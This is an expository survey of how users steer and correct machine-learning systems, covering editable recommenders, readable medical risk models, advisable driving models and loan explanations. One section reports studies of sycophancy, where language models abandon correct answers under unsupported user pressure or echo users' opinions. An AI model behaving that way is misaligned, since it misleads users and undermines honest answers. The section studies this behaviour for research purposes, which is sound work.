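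Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained 20 classifiers to recognise one kind of object each, such as a giraffe, from one picture with the object and one without. A second labelled pair raised accuracy by 8.21 percentage points on average. When LIMEADE also used advice about which regions of the new pictures mattered, accuracy rose by 9.33 points. A program simulated the users' advice, partly from outlines that people had drawn around the objects. LIMEADE also used similar unlabelled images, which the comparison method did not, so these may account for some of the difference. When the classifiers started with ten examples, the advice brought no significant improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that by then the models may already have learned where the object was, or that the background may also have been useful.

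### Steering in ordinary language

Semantic Sanity's users could only react to terms that the site offered them. Recommenders built on language models let people write what they want. In one common design, the model summarises a user's history as a short plain-text profile, which the user can then correct. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a wrongly inferred dislike and adding an interest in horror films. According to *SteerEval* (2026), earlier work largely assumed that such edits would change the recommendations. A profile that looks accurate also doesn't guarantee good recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025), which applies such profiles to scientific papers, cites a music study in which how well people felt a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well the recommendations performed.

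The best evidence that edits change a feed comes from Instagram. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Meta that shows users a list of their inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. In 41% of the rejections, they had watched such content without being interested in it, which a system learning only from behaviour is bound to mistake for interest. LIMEADE adds advice to the training data, where later ratings can outweigh it, but CLEAR stores users' edits separately and its later inferences cannot overwrite them. CLEAR then searches for matching videos and reserves places for them near the top of the feed.

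On the day users added interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. A randomised experiment that stopped the system from acting on additions cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, so the edits had a large effect on what people saw. It is less clear whether people were better off. They liked 11.55% of the videos that matched a declared interest, against 9.90% of their other recommendations, but they skipped more of the matching videos within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. Less viewing time is not necessarily a failure, because people may ask for things other than what they would watch longest. These figures compare different videos shown to the same people, so they do not show how people would have responded to the whole feed without this user control.

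*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for another Meta system, which takes typed or spoken requests such as "fewer political reels". In large randomised tests on live users, it improved the feed's relevance and users' sentiment. It can also explain a post by citing the request that led to it, much as MYCIN answered "You said so".

A smaller experiment with films had similar results to the one on Semantic Sanity. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) combined an ordinary film recommender's ranking with a second ranking of how well each film fits a written request. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried genre and decade filters with and without written requests. They rated their control at 5.4 out of 7 with written requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The share of recommended films that they marked as interesting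 rose from 14% to 16%, which was not a significant difference. The recommendations did include fewer films they had already seen, 5% instead of 15%.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, did find that people liked the content itself more. They asked 400 people to describe, in their own words, a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The other half wrote a new description using fuller instructions that covered mostly the same points. Everyone rated 20 posts from each of their two feeds, shown in random order.

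People who had been interviewed liked 56% of the posts in the new feed and 50% in the old one, and disliked 22% against 28%. When asked to choose, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% the old. The fuller instructions made no significant difference to either measure. Being able to write freely was therefore not enough, because people left out requirements they noticed only when prompted. The interview also made people stricter. They rated even the posts from their first feed lower than the other group did, so simply comparing the two groups' ratings would have understated the benefit. Satisfaction scores may mislead in the same way whenever people learn what they want by giving advice.

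Users still need explanations when they can instruct a system in ordinary language, because the system can misread a request or a reaction. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) gave ten people three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed and kept the ranking method the same throughout. Seven saw the system misjudge why they had reacted to a post. Their experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could see and correct what the system had recorded. Quick reactions also left stored preferences that later combined in unwanted ways, and people could clean these up only if the system let them inspect the list.

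## A medical risk model that doctors can read and edit

Semantic Sanity had to turn a click on a word into a training example. Some models instead store what a user wants to change as a single number or curve. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. The model had learned a dangerous pattern, which people could see and remove.

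### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

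The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

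Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible but still readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned about chest pain too, but the rule learner had produced no rule about it that could have warned anyone.

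### One curve for each input

The newer model is a generalized additive model. It gives each input its own curve, reads one number off each curve for the patient, and adds the numbers up:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline shared by everyone. f₁ might be the curve for age and f₂ the curve for breathing rate. The last kind of term covers two inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and it can be viewed as a heatmap. The pneumonia model uses 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The score is in log-odds, which can be converted to a probability: risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

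The table shows an invented patient, aged 80, who has asthma and is breathing fast.

| Term | As learned | Asthma removed | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Breathing rate | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Score | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Risk of death | 17% | 23% | 31% |

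If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it would send this patient home using the learned model but admit them using either edited model. The edit doesn't change predictions for patients whose asthma term was already zero, and it doesn't change any other curve.

The curves on the screen are the ones the model adds up, so they show directly how it reaches a prediction, and a doctor who redraws one changes the model. Explanations of opaque models are only estimates, and Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how rough they can be in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They built an additive model that detects past heart attacks from a health survey of 442,067 people, then ran post-hoc explanation methods on it as if it were opaque. They knew the true importance of every input, so they could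 check the results. Only about six of the ten inputs that LIME, one of these methods, ranked as most important were in the true top ten, however many samples it used.

An exact curve can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise surfaces in popular additive models are often so jagged that people cannot check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative forces each surface into a simple bell shape. On six data sets, it performed about as well as additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as well as those with them. A model can also be too large to inspect in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, although a doctor can still look at the few that matter most for one patient.

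### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, once the data is properly prepared. People who can read a model also find and fix faults in the data, which may raise accuracy by more than a complex method would. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

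Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about machine learning, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard learning methods did no better than readable ones at this task.

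Medical comparisons give mixed support. They usually use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The figures for falls come from *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), whose readable model is a scoring system for hospital staff.

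| Outcome | Readable model | Best opaque model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Past heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Fall in hospital | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The first row makes the additive model look slightly better than it should, because it leaves out the 1990s neural network. That network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, while the additive model beat it by 0.014. The gap in the last row is larger than it looks, because the scoring system puts 9% of pairs in the wrong order and the opaque model only 6%. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also found that an additive model performed worse than an opaque one, scoring 0.900 against 0.917.

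In the heart attack study, the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that usually follow from heart disease (a diagnosis of angina and a chest scan) lowered each of the ten models' scores by about 0.05. The ten scores were then within 0.005 of one another.

Readable models compare less well on larger benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) compared methods on each data set and ranked them by Elo rating, the system used for chess players. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, scored 1292 in its strongest form. LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, scored 1532. The 240-point gap means that LightGBM would win about four comparisons in five. Elo does not show the size of the wins, but *TabArena* also compared the methods' errors. On average, the best method on each data set had 14.4% less error than the additive model and 8.3%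 less than LightGBM.

Opaque models have since improved again. The best are now foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables that need little or no fitting to a new one. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the best of them scores 400 points above LightGBM, and in *TabAbax* (2026), a newer one scores 547 points above it. Either lead means winning more than nine in ten comparisons with LightGBM.

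*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence on the other side. Across 300 data sets, its additive model came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. The researchers also tested the models on whole regions of the data that they had removed from training. The additive model's accuracy fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 data sets, perhaps because smooth curves extend more sensibly into gaps. This matters in medicine, where a new hospital's patients may differ from the old one's. But the model includes every pair of inputs, so the 46 pneumonia inputs would give a doctor 1,035 surfaces to read.

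These results support a weaker claim than Rudin's. On data in tables, readable models are often only slightly less accurate than opaque ones, and sometimes just as accurate, but nobody can tell which without training both kinds. It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for tasks with two categories. This evidence fits well with one of Rudin's policy proposals, that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

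With images, however, a reader learns nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, because the same pixel may fall on a lung in one X-ray and on a rib in the next. In text, a word's contribution likewise depends on the words around it. Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends this claim to the hardest image benchmarks. The designs it cites are readable in a looser sense than an additive model, since a large network still turns the pixels into features that people can name.

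### Correcting a concept

One of those designs is the concept bottleneck model. An ordinary network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays predicts the grade directly from the pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then predicts the grade from those alone. A doctor who sees no bone spur can set that concept to "absent", and the second stage recalculates the grade. This correction affects only one patient, whereas redrawing a curve changes the model for every patient.

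*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested such corrections with a program that supplied the true value of any concept. Correcting a single concept was sometimes enough to fix a wrong prediction. But models that were about equally accurate beforehand benefited by different amounts. Corrections helped less when the second stage was a simple weighted sum, which is easier to read, than when it was more complex. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts. Both papers simulated a user who is never wrong, so a busy doctor would probably achieve smaller gains.

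The training data must also record which concepts are present in each image. With 20 concepts and 10,000 X-rays, that means 200,000 judgements, many of which need a specialist. Some recent versions use language models to reduce this work. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several that use other models to generate and refine concepts for a task. Someone still has to check that the network's "bone spur" matches what a doctor means by the term. If it does not, a doctor's correction may have an unintended effect.

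A subtler problem is leakage. The first stage usually passes on a number such as 0.83 instead of a yes or no. During training, the network can learn to encode other information about the image in small differences in that number, and the second stage learns to use it. The grade then depends on more than the named concepts, so the explanation is no longer faithful. Corrections also work less well, because replacing 0.83 with 1 erases whatever else the number carried. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a training penalty to limit how much information the concepts can carry.

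### When the edit is wrong

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models by dragging, smoothing or deleting parts of their curves. Working with a physician, they used it on the pneumonia model and set the effect of asthma to zero. The model's age curve dropped so sharply after 100 that those patients had the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000, and two of them who had survived were now classified as high-risk. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

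Those two errors do not prove that the edit was bad, and an edit that caused no errors might still be harmful. The records describe patients who had already received treatment, so a model that correctly stops counting asthma as protective will tend to fit them slightly worse. TEIRESIAS could test an expert's new rule against the case that had gone wrong, but here the test data contain the same distortion as the training data, so the doctor has to judge whether the edit is right. Caruana and colleagues thought that the drop in predicted risk after age 100 was probably an artefact of having so few patients that old, but they acknowledged that people who reach that age might be unusually resilient.

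Doctors' edits also reflect their values. In a model of sepsis in children, the physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, while accepting that many were probably measurement errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that a doctor might make the opposite edit to the same curve in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

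Doctors can also mistake a curve for a causal effect. In the pneumonia model, patients with no blood urea measurement had a lower risk, but skipping the test did not protect them. Doctors presumably skip it for people who look healthy. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations and that adding or removing other inputs would change the shape of some curves. *FlagGAM* (2026) likewise warns users not to treat the rules its model learns as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts have validated them. The asthma curve accurately summarised the records, and people recognised the danger only because they knew about the intensive care.

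Deleting a curve may also not remove its influence. The heart attack model of Bin Tareaf and colleagues detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over repeated runs. Removing every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Adding a separate baseline for each sex reduced it to 1.0. Using a different cut-off for each sex did about as well, and that also worked on an opaque model, but editing let anyone inspect and reverse the change.

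Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, though they came from the online forum of a library for building such models and already used them at work. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying, and five participants found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to keep the curve moving in a single direction and the other because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The study measured how much people liked the tool, but did not test whether their edits improved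 the predictions.

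## Taking advice in ordinary language: a driving model and chat assistants

To edit a risk model, a doctor has to know which curve to redraw and by how much. A passenger in a self-driving car can't make such a precise correction, but can say that there are people in the crosswalk. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) built a model that takes a line of such advice and video from a roof camera, and predicts the speed and steering angle that a human driver would choose.

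### How a sentence reaches the steering wheel

The team used 5,675 video clips, mostly of city driving around San Francisco. Each clip was about 20 seconds long, and together they ran to more than 32 hours. Annotators watched each clip and wrote, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and what the driver should be watching. The team then reworded the descriptions of actions as instructions, so "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection".

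One neural network divides each video frame into a grid of 12 by 20 cells and describes each cell with 64 numbers. A second network turns the advice into another 64 numbers, which stay the same for the whole clip. The model multiplies each cell's numbers by the advice's numbers, one by one. If a cell's first three numbers are 2, 1 and 3 and the advice's are 0, 2 and 1, the products are 0, 2 and 3, so the advice removes one feature of the scene and doubles another. The model also gives each cell an attention weight, which scales how much that cell contributes. It multiplies by the advice's numbers again just before computing speed and steering, because an instruction such as "go straight" gives little information about where to look.

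A heatmap of the attention weights shows the passenger whether the word "pedestrians" drew the model's attention to the pedestrians. Regions with almost no weight can hardly have affected the output, but a high weight doesn't prove that a region changed it.

The table gives the median difference between the model's predictions and what the human driver did. For the last row, the team trained the model to look at the same places with and without the sentence.

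| Advice in training | Advice in testing | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.98 | 3.92 |
| What to do | What to do | 4.25 | 3.53 |
| What to watch | What to watch | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| What to watch | None | 3.36 | 3.96 |

Advice about what to watch cut the speed error by 18%. Advice about what to do improved steering but slightly increased the speed error, although the paper's text reports better scores for every advisable model. The model in the last row kept nearly all of the speed gain with no advice during the test, so most of the benefit apparently came from training on an instructor's remarks. A deeper image network helped more than either kind of advice, cutting the speed error from 3.78 to 2.89 in a model trained on both kinds.

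The experiment also did nothing to teach the model that a passenger can be mistaken. The advice described the clip, and the test scored the model on matching the driver in the same clip, so the advice was always right.

*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) moved the advice into training, as general rules such as slowing down when the road is wet. As it drives, the model writes a sentence describing the scene ("the light is red"), turns that into a sentence about what to do ("the car is stopped"), and passes the second sentence to the controller. These sentences explain the driving and are also part of the computation, as MYCIN's rules were, though the controller also uses the image and could depart from the sentence it receives. The rules reduced the median error in the car's predicted path over the next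 three seconds from 1.35 to 0.81 metres. When the model was not given the car's current speed, they reduced the error only from 2.28 to 2.14 metres.

In a simulator, this model sometimes failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings. It failed less often when someone told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people who judged the system trusted it slightly more when they saw its explanations, and significantly more when they also saw it take advice. They saw only good advice, so the result gives little evidence of how much people would trust a car that also took bad advice. Neither team tested its model in a real car.

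### A shared vocabulary

The driving models learned their own links between words and images, and nobody can list the concepts those links cover. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary, in which a system would keep an explicit set of its users' concepts, whatever it uses internally. Concepts that a network forms for efficiency would not serve this purpose, because people may have no words for them.

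One prototype explains why an opaque program chose its plan over the one the user expected. It samples the program's behaviour to work out, in the user's concepts, what an action requires or costs. Another prototype passes the user's advice to a program that learns from raw pixels. The user names the objects that matter, and an ordinary object detector finds them in the image, so the user doesn't have to mark the regions by hand.

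Someone first has to collect the concepts from users, developers, documents about the field or existing databases of labelled scenes. The work of compiling a list can be shared across several systems. Each system then has to link the concepts to its own data, usually by training a classifier for each concept on examples that do and don't show it. The classifier will make mistakes. It also has to apply the concept to the same cases the user would, which is the same problem that arises when a network's concept of a "bone spur" differs from a doctor's.

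Noticing that a concept is missing is harder. Suppose the driver of the tall van rejects three routes because of low bridges, and all three happen to pass through the old town. A system with a concept for "old town" but none for "low bridge" can wrongly conclude that the driver is avoiding the old town, since that explanation fits all three rejections. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a system should always treat what it infers from a user's behaviour as uncertain. When it detects a possible gap in its concepts, it could highlight the parts of the scene that seem to matter and ask the user for the missing word.

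Language models have made it much easier to collect concepts because they learn their vocabulary from human-written text. A chat assistant can therefore take almost any sentence as advice, true or false.

### When should an assistant give way?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it defers too easily to what a user believes or wants to hear. A fair test has to measure both how often the model abandons a right answer under pressure and how often it corrects a wrong one, because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

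In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. According to a summary in *PARROT* (2025), the overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, and most of the changes were corrections. Plain contradiction produced the most corrections, while rebuttals with invented citations led models to abandon right answers most often. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the 58% combines correcting wrong answers with abandoning right ones, since a user would want a model to correct a mistake after a valid challenge.

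Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure separately from whether they update on evidence, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?". When it was wrong, it received a note with real evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

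| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected (reference) | Wrong answers corrected (user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer after an unsupported assertion than to correct a wrong one after seeing evidence. The comparison is a little unfair because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder. Still, Qwen3 shows that a model can resist most pressure that comes without evidence and accept about half of the valid corrections.

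These are small models, and how much they can write before answering again matters a lot. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". With replies limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The challenge contained no information, but it gave the model a chance to work through the problem. Other small models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

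Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of challenged answers that were right, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

This is the same identity as the earlier one for people who receive recommendations, except that here the model receives the advice. Qwen3 4B started at 66%, so with long replies it gained 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or 5.7 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about eight points. In real use, people presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, so their challenges would be more useful than those in this experiment.

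Larger models differ just as much. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven frontier models varied widely in how often they abandoned right answers, even when their accuracy was similar. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six models arithmetic problems that required tracking a calculation through several rounds, with extended reasoning turned off or kept low. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of the reworked replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, mostly switched answers without showing any working, and when the user voiced a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

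Huang and Zhang also planted complete derivations as Sonnet's own earlier answers to 21 problems. Sonnet corrected a faulty derivation in 57% of replies under one kind of challenge and 38% under the other, and abandoned a sound one in 6% and 4%. A user would hope for this behaviour, but it depends on having something to recalculate. On moral questions, where there was nothing to check, the models most easily moved by an opposing opinion were not the ones most easily moved by simple doubt, so a single sycophancy score can't describe both tendencies.

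### Training for approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is how developers train assistants. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, even when they are mistaken, training rewards the assistant for agreeing.

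Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before approval training, the models learn to continue ordinary text and then to imitate example conversations. By the end of that second stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after approval training. Approval training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and it made two of the three models less likely to abandon a right factual answer when challenged. The largest later increase was in how often one model echoed users' opinions, and it came after a further stage that rewards answers a program can check.

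The three models have at most eight billion parameters, and a commercial assistant that learns from millions of user ratings might behave differently. But the results suggest that a developer who fixes only the approval stage will miss much of the problem.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether the models are seeking approval. They told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the models' answers about equally in both cases. The same claim shifted them far more when it came from an apparently credible source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to whatever they read in the conversation, including users' claims.

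If so, making a model less likely to adopt users' suggestions may make it less likely to adopt anyone's. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Half of these suggestions were right, so Opus's lower rate is not necessarily better. When a credible source made them, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Instructions telling a model not to defer to users also made it less responsive to credible sources.

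Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models to stick to their answers. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training cut the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 abandoned by 33 points, but it also cut valid corrections by about 50 points. On questions about obscure people and things, it cut abandoned answers by 42 points and slightly increased valid corrections. When the training targeted both goals, keeping right answers and making valid corrections, both improved on three of four question sets for Llama 3.1, but on only one of four for Qwen3, which was the steadiest model before training. Steadiness and openness to correction can therefore conflict in these models, but they don't always. Checking, as Sonnet 4.6 did, may be the more promising remedy.

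### Asking before answering

Checking does not help when the user's advice is a preference. Assistants increasingly ask about preferences before they answer, so users give their advice earlier and there is less to correct afterwards.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how these questions affect the people who answer them. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences. Every participant saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the lock task, the assistant might ask whether users wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that would arrive in two weeks, although the task required installation within one week.

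| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and flawed answers, so the questions did little to change how well people could tell the two apart. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they did not report more trust in the assistant. They also accepted flawed answers more often when the flaw was in a part of the task that a question had touched on (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

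Part of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers now fitted people's wishes, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%. The experiment also fixed the number of flawed answers in advance, whereas in practice good questions should lead to better answers. It therefore measured how the questions affect people's vigilance, but can't show whether they do more good than harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should check their own work most carefully on the points they have asked about, since users are most likely to stop checking there.

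## A refused loan: giving the reasons or saying what to change

People who have just been refused a loan usually want to know why and what to do before applying again, but one true statement may not answer both questions.

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score, counting money in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 30:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years of credit history − debt

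| | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 44 | 2 |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Debt | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Score | 19 | 32 | 13 |

Credit history accounts for 12 of the 13 points, so an honest explanation of the refusal would name it. It is a poor recommendation, though, because credit history grows only with time, and the applicant would have to wait five and a half years if nothing else changed. Repaying the debt would add 5 points and raising income to 52 would add 6, which together would bring the score to 30. But debt was not a reason for the refusal, because the applicant owes less than the typical approved applicant.

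Opacity plays no part in this conflict, since the formula is as readable as a model can be.

The reason also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Someone with an income of 60, two years of credit history and a debt of 4 would score exactly 30. Compared with that person, the refused applicant falls short by 10 points on income, 1 on debt and none on credit history. A lender that wants to give a single reason has to choose a comparison and should say which one it chose.

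### The nearest approved profile is not a plan

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the smallest sufficient change. It reveals little about how the model works, so a lender can give one for an opaque model and keep its formula secret. Wachter and colleagues hope these explanations will help people understand a decision, contest it (if the lender had the wrong income on file, for instance) and get a better result next time.

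The smallest change depends on how a method compares years with dollars. The refused applicant could reach 30 by earning 22 thousand more or by waiting five and a half years. If the method counts a year as 3 thousand of income, the wait equals 16.5 thousand and is the smaller change. If it counts a year as 5 thousand, the wait equals 27.5 thousand and the raise is smaller. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that methods usually take this exchange rate from the spread of values in the training data. Two lenders with different data could therefore tell the same person to do different things, and neither rate necessarily reflects how hard each change would be for that person.

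Algorithmic recourse means the actions someone can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the nearest approved profile shows people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Changing one input usually changes others. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest approved profiles have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

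A recommendation can also fail because of its side effects. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. The higher ground is colder, so the yield may not improve.

They compared the two approaches on records of German loan applicants. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method's advice was, in effect, to wait six years. Their method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. Across 50 applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than theirs when the lender used logistic regression and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

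The direction of this result was certain in advance, because their method searches for the least effort under an assumed set of causal links, and they prove that no ordinary recommendation can require less effort under those same links. They estimated the links by fitting straight lines to the data. If the links are wrong, the applicant may do what the method recommends and still be refused.

### What a lender has to assume

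Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few inputs. One concerns the exchange rate between inputs, and another is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender considers both income and length of employment but tells an applicant only to earn more. Taking a better-paid job resets the length of employment to zero, which may lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise in the current job improves both inputs, so a smaller raise would be enough. The applicant can't know from the lender's advice that changing jobs is a mistake.

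Such explanations also assume that the inputs matter only to this decision. A person who plans to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job just to get a loan. The explanations also assume that the model will stay the same, that moving an input in the recommended direction always helps, and that the outcome is simply yes or no. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long does worse. Lenders also set interest rates, so a recommendation that gets someone an expensive loan may be useless for getting a cheap one, and the lender could choose to explain how to get whichever loan earns it the most.

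A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by learning more about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade the privacy of the people it is meant to help. A lender could instead leave the choice to the applicant by offering several routes to approval, or a tool for trying out changes. But with enough tries, people could work out the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret.

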